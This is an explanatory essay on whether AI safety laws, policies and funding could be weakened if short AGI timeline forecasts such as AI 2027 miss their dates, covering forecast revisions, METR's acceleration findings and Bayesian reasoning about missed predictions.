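# Will AI safety measures survive if the risk forecasts behind them are late?

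## How a safety measure can come to depend on a forecast

An AI safety measure is a law, company policy, institution or funding programme meant to reduce serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Governments, companies and foundations have adopted many of them since 2023. Supporters often argued that preparation had to start at once because forecasts suggested AI might match human experts within a few years. AI may take longer than that to reach this level. If the forecast dates pass and life has changed little, legislators and funders may decide that the danger was imaginary and drop the precautions, possibly just as the danger becomes real.

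The measures include laws, company policies, government institutions and funding programmes. California's SB 53 is a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of interviews in MIT Technology Review in December 2025, calls it the first major American AI safety bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a company policy called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, explain that this policy requires stricter safeguards for certain dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research autonomously. A rule like this, which applies when an AI system shows a stated ability, whatever the date, is a capability trigger. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government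 body that tests advanced models. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, runs a funding programme for AI safety research.

### What the forecasts predict

People who work on AI use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) collects several from the heads of AI companies. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2028. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "a few thousand days" away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

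These are forecasts of capability, in the form "AI will be able to do X by year Y", and the year depends heavily on how X is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two sound nearly alike. Some of this 69-year gap is an effect of phrasing, but some may be real, since full automation requires employers to put the machines to work as well as engineers to build them. The RAND study therefore distinguishes three events: a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; firms later build it into products and workflows; and later still it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. When American factories electrified, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to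 respond. AI need not repeat that lag, since software spreads faster than electric motors did, but a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

A forecast of harm claims that AI will cause some disaster by year Y, which is different from forecasting a capability. For the disaster to happen, the capability has to arrive, then somebody has to misuse the system or its developers have to lose control of it, and the safeguards have to fail. If the disaster requires the capability, its probability is the chance that the capability arrives in time multiplied by the chance of disaster given that it does. A 2026 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, takes its title from a reply that makes this split: *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above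 10%*. The replier also put the chance of "doom", given AGI, at no more than 10%, which implies at most a 1% chance of doom from an AGI built that year. This calculation leaves out AI short of AGI, which could still do serious damage, for instance in cyberattacks or biology. So a capability forecast can come true on schedule while the harm never comes, and a public that was told only that catastrophe would follow the capability may count that as a false alarm.

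A single year also doesn't show how unsure most forecasters are. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then, so even that year would probably pass without it. His median year, by which he gave a 50% chance, was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

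Ord doubts that many people hear it this way. They take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. A forecast is missed when its stated date passes without the predicted event, whatever probability the forecaster gave, so even good forecasters will miss many.

### Dates in the text, in the argument and in the budget

Some safety measures depend on a date because they contain one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The draft federal bill described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Neither date necessarily came from a forecast about AI. But when a measure has a time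 limit, anyone who wants to keep it has to win the argument again on a date that legislators fixed years earlier, whatever the forecasts are by then. A time limit can also restore regulation, because states get their powers back when an override of their laws lapses. By contrast, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently and set up a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

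Even a permanent measure can depend on a forecast date if its advocates used that date to win support for it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, and on that basis called for an urgent pause in frontier development. If 2027 ended without such a system, anyone defending a pause adopted on those grounds would need a new premise. The campaigner who started that Effective Altruism Forum thread went further and proposed that the deadline for a global treaty against superintelligence should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of existing, which the campaigner took to be 2026, rather than the median year. An early deadline makes sense because nobody should wait for even odds when the whole world is at stake. But if the 10% estimate is right, this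 deadline has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, which would make its supporters look foolish, and a more cautious deadline would make that outcome more likely.

Supporters of safety measures can also argue for urgency from the pace of AI progress rather than from a date. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues for legislation because AI is improving quickly. A long slowdown would weaken that argument, but the passing of a particular date would not. When supporters do name a year, their critics also reason from it. An article in Lawfare, which objects to blind faith in the inevitable success of current AI methods, argues that even a later date for superintelligence changes which policies make sense.

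It is harder to tell whether a budget depends on a forecast, because funders seldom publish the timeline behind a spending plan. A foundation that expects AI to transform the world in 2028 has good reason to spend quickly on projects that produce results within two years, and little reason to pay for doctorates or the founding of a new research field. If the transformation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, much of the money will be gone and the slow projects will not have begun. Funders do take an interest in timelines. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the best known of those based on trends in computing power, was work for Open Philanthropy. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety may be betting on early AI rather than only insuring against it, but he says he isn't sure, because nobody can see the whole portfolio. He uses his own case to argue that slow projects can still be worthwhile.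 A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the prospect of being too late removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (MacAskill and Taylor, 2026) also questions the habit of basing career and funding decisions on short timelines.

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether they are useful on any timeline. They count government expertise and the capacity to test AI systems as useful on any timeline, but think aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. This is a useful way to judge a measure's content, but a measure that passes the test can still depend politically on a forecast. A testing institute would be worth having whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. If ministers funded it because they were told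 AGI would arrive in 2027, and it hasn't arrived by 2028, the institute may still struggle to keep its funding.

### The cry-wolf worry

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, described the danger in 2023, when prominent AI scientists and company heads were warning of extinction and political leaders had begun to take them seriously. He thought AI capable of such harm was most likely more than ten years away. If so, he wrote, people would see the benefits and some of the ordinary harms of ordinary AI over the next few years, but nothing near a catastrophe, and by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look a bit silly. The world would only then be entering the period of greatest risk, when it most needed its leaders to act together, and those leaders would remember that the earlier warning had seemed wrong.

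By the end of 2025, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had told MIT Technology Review that some of the aggressive AGI forecasts were setting AI safety advocates up for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment if 2027 passed without AGI. She expected people who worry about AI safety to lose credibility even if they had never given a short timeline. David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, said in the same set of interviews that if 2027 looked fairly normal, people would feel that a whole worldview had been falsified. He complained that listeners kept assuming he held short timelines, though his case for acting did not depend on them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, also warns in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that nobody may listen when true AGI does arrive.

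Toner and Krueger were talking about a missed capability forecast, while Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about harm that fails to appear, which is harder to avoid. Suppose the November forecast is right and AI takes over the work of AI researchers during 2027. Toner's condition would then probably not be met, but if no disaster followed within a year or two, the public could still become sceptical in the way Ó hÉigeartaigh described.

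Some readers of his post thought him too gloomy. One replied that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would be impressive enough by 2033 that few people would accuse the advocates of 2023 of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible to likely. Another commenter did not believe that policy debates work that way, arguing that people would benefit from impressive AI and so see it as harmless. The longer the predicted catastrophe stayed away, the easier it would become to say that the doomsayers had slowed down something wonderful for nothing. This commenter thought visible everyday harms might not help either, since anger over lost jobs or misinformation might lead to limits on how industry uses AI but leave the more dangerous research alone.

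Later events offer some support to both sides. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which achieved state-of-the-art benchmark scores but disappointed many people. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong", according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. These officials dismissed the forecasts more than a year before the 2027 date could be missed, even though AI was obviously powerful. By December 2026, however, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which would override stronger state laws. Any damage to the advocates' credibility in 2025 did not keep Congress away from the subject for long.

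### From a missed date to a weakened measure

The worry is really a chain of events. A date passes without the predicted event. People who had heard the date then believe less in the danger, and they respond more weakly to later warnings. That gives the opponents of a safety measure a political opening. Finally legislators, executives or funders weaken the measure. Every link can fail, and the whole is less likely than any of its parts. If each of the four steps after the missed date had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chain would run to its end about one time in four. (The 70% is only for illustration.)

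A missed forecast may hardly change what people believe. Someone who understood that Kokotajlo gave 2028 a 27% chance has little to revise when 2028 passes, and most voters may never have heard the date. People who do become more doubtful may still keep up precautions, just as they buy fire insurance while thinking a fire unlikely. Researchers have studied whether false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings, an effect called warning fatigue, for tornadoes and other hazards. Public doubt endangers a measure only if some company or politician wants it gone and has the means to attack it, and an accident involving AI could take away their opportunity. Some measures are also much easier to remove than others. Repealing a statute takes a majority, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy and a foundation can decline to renew a grant.

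The links can also come in a different order. In the reaction to GPT-5, the political attack came before the forecast date had passed. Measures also weaken for reasons unrelated to forecasts, such as a change of government or a company's fear of falling behind a rival. If Congress guts a safety law in 2028, it might have done so even without a missed forecast.

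## How the AI forecasts of 2025 and 2026 have fared

*AI 2027*, the best-known of the short-timeline forecasts, could still prove right, because 2027 has not begun. Its forecasters have changed their dates several times since publishing it, first making them later and then earlier again. Many smaller predictions from 2025 have already come due, and they were too cautious more often than too bold.

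### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. It starts with unreliable AI assistants in 2025. During 2027, OpenBrain automates all of its coding and then develops superintelligence. The scenario has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo and colleagues had run about 25 tabletop exercises and taken comments from more than 100 people, and they called the scenario their best guess.

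The year 2027 was the AI 2027 authors' modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, but their median years were later. This is normal for forecasts of this kind, because AGI could hardly have arrived much before 2027 but could easily take until 2035 or 2050, and those late possibilities pull the median past the mode. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by their own organisation, the AI Futures Project. So both men thought 2027 would more likely than not end without AGI.

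*AI 2027* put its authors' longer median timelines in a footnote, and readers could not have learned of them from the title. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote "we think" once and then used the plain future tense for what coding agents would do in 2027. The team reported almost a million visitors to the website within weeks, and most of them presumably skipped the footnotes. The team added a paragraph to the foreword only in November 2025, saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely.

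Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn that AI could cause human extinction, later wrote that the title "AI 2027" had struck him as "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He had kept quiet because he expected an objection to have no effect. Kokotajlo answered that the team had asked Yudkowsky for advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had complained. Yudkowsky conceded that his silence might have been a mistake. Kokotajlo's first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", but with hindsight he preferred a title without a year, "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

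Another participant in that discussion thought the title hardly mattered. On this view, if AI is plainly no ordinary technology at the end of 2027, nobody will criticize the authors for the year they chose, and if it still looks ordinary, the title "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism. That seems right for the two extremes. But 2027 could also end with AI that is extremely powerful and still needs human researchers, and opponents could then easily quote the year in the title.

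Other critics suspected that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had picked an early date to frighten people. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed the timeline was that short, and that he had stated his uncertainty on the front page and in interviews. He and his co-authors had also written in the foreword that they were risking being wrong in public so that others could judge, years later, who had been right. Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts support his account of what he believed. His median was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025, by which time the team had a full draft, and he moved it to 2028 in February, two months before publication.

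### Later dates, then earlier ones

Opinion about AI timelines swung widely during 2025. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who looked into the swing, recalls that short timelines became widespread in the AI world early in the year, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, forecasts moved back to later dates than before those models appeared.

The disappointing release of GPT-5 in August was weaker evidence of slowing progress than many people thought, including White House officials, who took it as a refutation. The name had led people to expect a leap, and a model can fall short of such hopes while staying on the trend that forecasters use. Lifland had already moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July, because of corrections to the team's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 in August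 after a conversation with another forecaster, and in November he said that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Neither gave GPT-5 as a reason in the post that lists these changes.

The team forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The team defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives each man's median date. The milestone changes in April 2026, and automated coders and superhuman AI researchers are expected before AGI, so dates from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

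| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (previously late 2029) | mid-2030 (previously early 2032) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
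| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

Newspapers made the shift to later forecasts look bigger than it was. The Guardian, for example, ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and several other papers had compared its old modal year with a new figure that was not a mode, and that some had implied the authors were once confident of 2027. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. In the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the authors said they had written to each publication and that the only one to reply denied any error.

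*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in the authors' own scenario. If a rise predicted to take six months took a year, the pace would be 50%. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model reached 74.5%. They had also predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, which was months too early, but its revenue was slightly above their prediction, at an annual rate of about $20 billion.

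The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors thought this method a worse indicator. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their figure to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later once they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. The authors graded their own forecasts, but they published the individual predictions and results for others to check.

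By April the forecast dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reminded readers in the subtitle of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had promised to update in both directions. Their main evidence was the time horizon, a measure by the independent evaluator METR of how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. They had thought it was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. That change rests more on judgement than on measurement, and it makes the forecast date a good deal earlier.

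In August the forecast dates moved slightly earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Three months later both men expected a more demanding milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027. The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews,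 and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

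Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which fits METR's figures (80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7). That put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Such an unlikely result is evidence against the model, the measurement or both. The team looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion, and then forecast using several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while the old model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

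Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Lorica still thinks the central finding is significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

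Faster research does not necessarily cause harm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Not everyone who takes the danger seriously accepted the team's 2027 forecast. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the METR result unsurprising, noting in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a few days after the forecasters' update, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, and he wanted plans that would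 also work if it took longer.

The update leaves the authors more open to criticism than they were in 2025, when their median forecasts for AGI were later than 2027. All of them now say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, so if it doesn't, they will have missed a forecast. They are less sure about AGI, which they give a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and critics may well forget that condition if a slowdown is the reason the date passes.

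The wording has not become much more careful either. The full title of the team's update ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a report for the news site Defense One, was more guarded. Its headline said superintelligent AI "may" arrive "as soon as next year".

### Most forecasters expected too little

*AI 2027* is one team's forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of results with the expectations of superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He took many of the predictions from a forecasting panel that asks all its members to predict the same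 quantities, such as a benchmark score at the end of a given year.

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. What they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some of the gaps between forecast and outcome were large. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem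 of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

Todd's scoring is limited evidence, partly because he judged his own forecasts. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his stated range and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Many of the quantities are scores in mathematics and coding, where AI has advanced fastest. Nearly everyone correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A forecaster can also underestimate progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI, and especially catastrophe, too early. Still, the results weaken the common claim that experts have spent two years promising more than AI delivered.

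### Alleged false alarms

Critics were accusing people who warned about AI of crying wolf before *AI 2027* was published. At the end of 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing systems and none had ended the world. Soon afterwards a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum looked for the failed predictions and found that several published accusations cited none. The writer then asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, and received none that qualified.

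The missing citations are better evidence than the Twitter appeal, since a critic who knew of a failed prediction would presumably have quoted it. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, many of them already sympathetic, and the writer both set the standard and applied it. The search was also limited to predictions of catastrophe, so a missed forecast of AGI would not have counted, and it ended before *AI 2027* came out. It can't show that no failed prediction of catastrophe exists. It also can't show that the public feels no fatigue, because people may grow tired of warnings that were too vague to be proved false.

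The closest to a clear false alarm came from StopAI, a protest group that reportedly claimed any model trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations risked causing extinction. Many models have since exceeded that threshold. The writer who reported the claim could not confirm that StopAI had made it, and asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

Much of what critics cited as failed predictions was a call for regulation, which people can make without predicting a disaster. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster, and neither did that year's joint statement on extinction risk or Yudkowsky's article in TIME. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI pioneer, did give a time frame in 2023, but he said smarter-than-human AI would come within five to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong until 2043. Still, people judge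 how worried someone is by how strict a rule they ask for. The Future Society, a think tank, proposed audits and possible pauses for a class of models that started at 10²³ operations, a size developers had already passed without disaster. The writer thought this was a mistake that fed the impression of crying wolf, but not a false prediction.

GPT-2, a language model and an ancestor of ChatGPT, is a harder case than advocates usually admit. OpenAI held back the full version until later in 2019 because it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse and wanted time to study them. Nobody had predicted a catastrophe, although people still cite the episode as the time the company thought a feeble text generator could end the world. The warning about misuse was still arguably a mild false alarm, since no great wave of misinformation from GPT-2 followed, but the delay did little harm.

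Companies' boasts about their own products should be judged separately from safety warnings, though the public can easily group the two together. An executive who says that AGI is close may be trying to raise money. Some boasts do come true. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics that most researchers had thought were decades away, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

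The real misses, such as the SWE-bench score and the OpenAI valuation in *AI 2027*, had specific dates, but they concerned how fast figures would change, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. The next prominent date is from Anthropic, which has predicted "powerful AI", which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's assessment, gave this about a 6% chance but credited the company for making a prediction at all. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by early 2027, the first well-known missed forecast will be a developer's.

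## What a missed date should change in belief and in action

Suppose 2027 ends and no AI can do what the forecasters described. According to probability theory, how far anyone should change their mind depends mostly on how much of the forecast's probability lay before that date and how much lay after it. Some people will instead conclude that the danger was imaginary, and some forecasters will insist that nothing has changed.

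### How far belief should fall

Suppose a forecast gives a 20% chance that AI will match human experts by the end of 2027 and an 80% chance that it ever will. Out of 100 equally likely futures, such AI arrives by the end of 2027 in 20, later in 60 and never in 20. If 2027 passes without it, the first 20 futures are ruled out. It arrives in 60 of the remaining 80, so the chance that it ever arrives falls from 80% to 75%.

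The general formula does the same thing. Let F be the chance that the forecaster gave of arrival by the date, and E the chance of arrival at any time. Then

chance that it ever arrives, given that it has not arrived by the date = (E − F) / (1 − F)

The numerator counts the futures in which the event happens later, and the denominator counts all the futures in which it hasn't happened yet, including those in which it never does.

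A second hypothetical forecaster is more confident about the date, giving an 80% chance that AI will match human experts by 2027 and a 90% chance that it ever will. If the 2027 date is missed, the formula puts the chance of it ever happening at (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 50%. This forecaster started out more confident than the first that AI would eventually match human experts, but should end up much less confident. The formula also works with any later date in place of "ever". Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of arrival by 2028 and 50% by 2030, so if 2028 passed without arrival, the chance of arrival by 2030 would be 32%.

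People are bad at this calculation. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave 61 students a problem about a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight equally likely drawers, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. The searcher opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing. The chance that the letter is in the desk, which the researchers called a hope function, should fall to 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven. A matching problem was about a late bus that might have stopped running for the night. None of the students gave a correct set of numbers for either problem.

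Most of the wrong answers came from holding a probability fixed when it should have changed. In 43 of 122 answers, students assumed that the overall chance stayed at its starting value. One wrote that it was "80%, and that's it!" In another 38, they kept the chance for each drawer at 10%, so they subtracted ten points from the total for every empty drawer and reached 10% after seven. The same two mistakes are easy to make about AI, and they cause large errors when a forecast covers a narrow range of dates.

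| | Broad forecast | Narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2027 | 20% | 80% |
| Chance ever, before the miss | 80% | 90% |
| Chance ever, after the miss | 75% | 50% |
| Under-reaction: ignoring the miss | 80% | 90% |
| Over-reaction: subtracting the lost years | 60% | 10% |

Falk and colleagues found that it helped to show students a picture of a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that they could see where the missing 20% was. A third of one group then got the numbers right, and in a later survey more than half of the answers were correct. But none of the 163 people in the two surveys managed to apply the method to the bus, which suggests that explaining one forecast clearly may not help people much with the next one.

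The students also had to estimate the chance that the letter was in the next drawer. This chance rises as the search goes on, from 10% for the first drawer to 33% for the last, even though the chance that the letter is in the desk at all keeps falling. Only 12 of the 61 students got both directions right. Raphael Falk, a geneticist, had felt both changes while waiting for a phone call that his dean might make between ten and eleven. By half past ten he was losing confidence that the dean would ring, but he was also increasingly nervous about putting another bottle of flies to sleep, in case the call came before he had inspected them.

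Something similar can happen with AI. Suppose the broad forecaster's 60 later futures are spread evenly over the 30 years after 2027, two to a year. The chance of arrival in 2028 was 2% at the start, but after an uneventful 2027 it is two of the 80 remaining futures, or 2.5%. The forecaster can therefore consistently be a little more doubtful that such AI will ever come and a little more worried that it will come in 2028.

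The chance that the next try succeeds rises only if the search uses up places to look. Falk and colleagues contrast this with a drunk man who keeps trying the same keys in the dark. Each failure makes it likelier that he has the wrong bunch, so the chance that the next key works falls. AI research could resemble either search. Each year of work brings success closer if researchers are clearing a short list of obstacles, but uneventful years are evidence against early success if nobody knows what is missing. A 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, quoted in the notes to the chapter's online edition, gives a simple model of the second kind, in which a coin toss each year decides whether AI arrives. A coin with a 10% chance of success would have had only a 0.3% chance of producing the 56 years without AI that followed the field's founding conference in 1956, while a coin with a 1% chance would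 more likely than not have produced them. Muehlhauser and Salamon offered this only as a starting point, because the model ignores everything else known about AI's progress.

That omission also matters for the invented forecasts. The formula accounts only for the missed date, but by the end of 2027 people will also know what AI can do, which should usually matter more. The formula also assumes that everyone would notice the event, but a company might build such a system and keep it secret for a while. If an arrival by 2027 had a one-in-five chance of staying hidden, the narrow forecast should fall only to 72%, not 50%, including the chance that the system already exists.

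### Trust in the forecaster

A missed date is also evidence about the forecaster. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, compares how likely that evidence was under each explanation.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance of happening by 2027, and a listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The real chance is 70% if the forecaster is reliable and 10% if not. The event then doesn't happen by 2027. That outcome had a 30% chance if the forecaster was reliable and a 90% chance if not, so it was three times as likely with an unreliable forecaster. The listener's confidence that the forecaster is reliable should therefore fall from 50% to 25%.

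If the forecaster had said 20%, the two chances of a miss would have been 80% and 90%, so close that trust should fall only to about 47%. About nine separate misses at 20% would lower trust as much as a single miss at 70%. A bolder forecast should also raise trust more if the event does happen, to 88% after a forecast of 70%, compared with 67% after one of 20%.

A missed date should lower people's trust in the forecaster, but how much it should lower their belief in the prediction depends on whether they had other reasons to believe it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the forecaster behind the narrow forecast (80% by 2027 and 90% ever) is reliable. Without that forecast, the listener would put the chances at 10% by 2027 and 80% ever. After a miss, their trust in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 18%, but their estimate of the chance that such AI ever comes should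 fall only from 85% to 73%. If they would otherwise have put the chance of it ever coming at 20%, that estimate should fall from 55% to 18%.

A missed date should damage the credibility of other people who worry about AI only to the extent that they relied on the same evidence or methods. A researcher who said 2040 all along correctly predicted the miss and should gain slightly in credibility. Helen Toner expects such people to lose credibility anyway. She may well be right about how the public will react, but the public would be making a mistake.

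### "Just off on timing"

Experts seldom revise their views as much as Bayes' rule requires. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. He distinguished "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. According to LeCompte's review of the book, which has the same title, foxes changed their views after a wrong forecast by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribed, and hedgehogs by only 19%. If the evidence required a drop from 50% to 25%, a typical fox would stop at about 35% and a typical hedgehog at about 45%. Some hedgehogs even became more confident after a wrong forecast. After a right forecast, hedgehogs moved 80% of the way.

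The experts explained their failed forecasts by saying that the event had almost happened, that an unlikely shock had intervened or that they had just been unlucky. The excuse that matters most for AI is that the event will still happen eventually, which Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) call the off-on-timing defence in *Forecasting Tournaments*.

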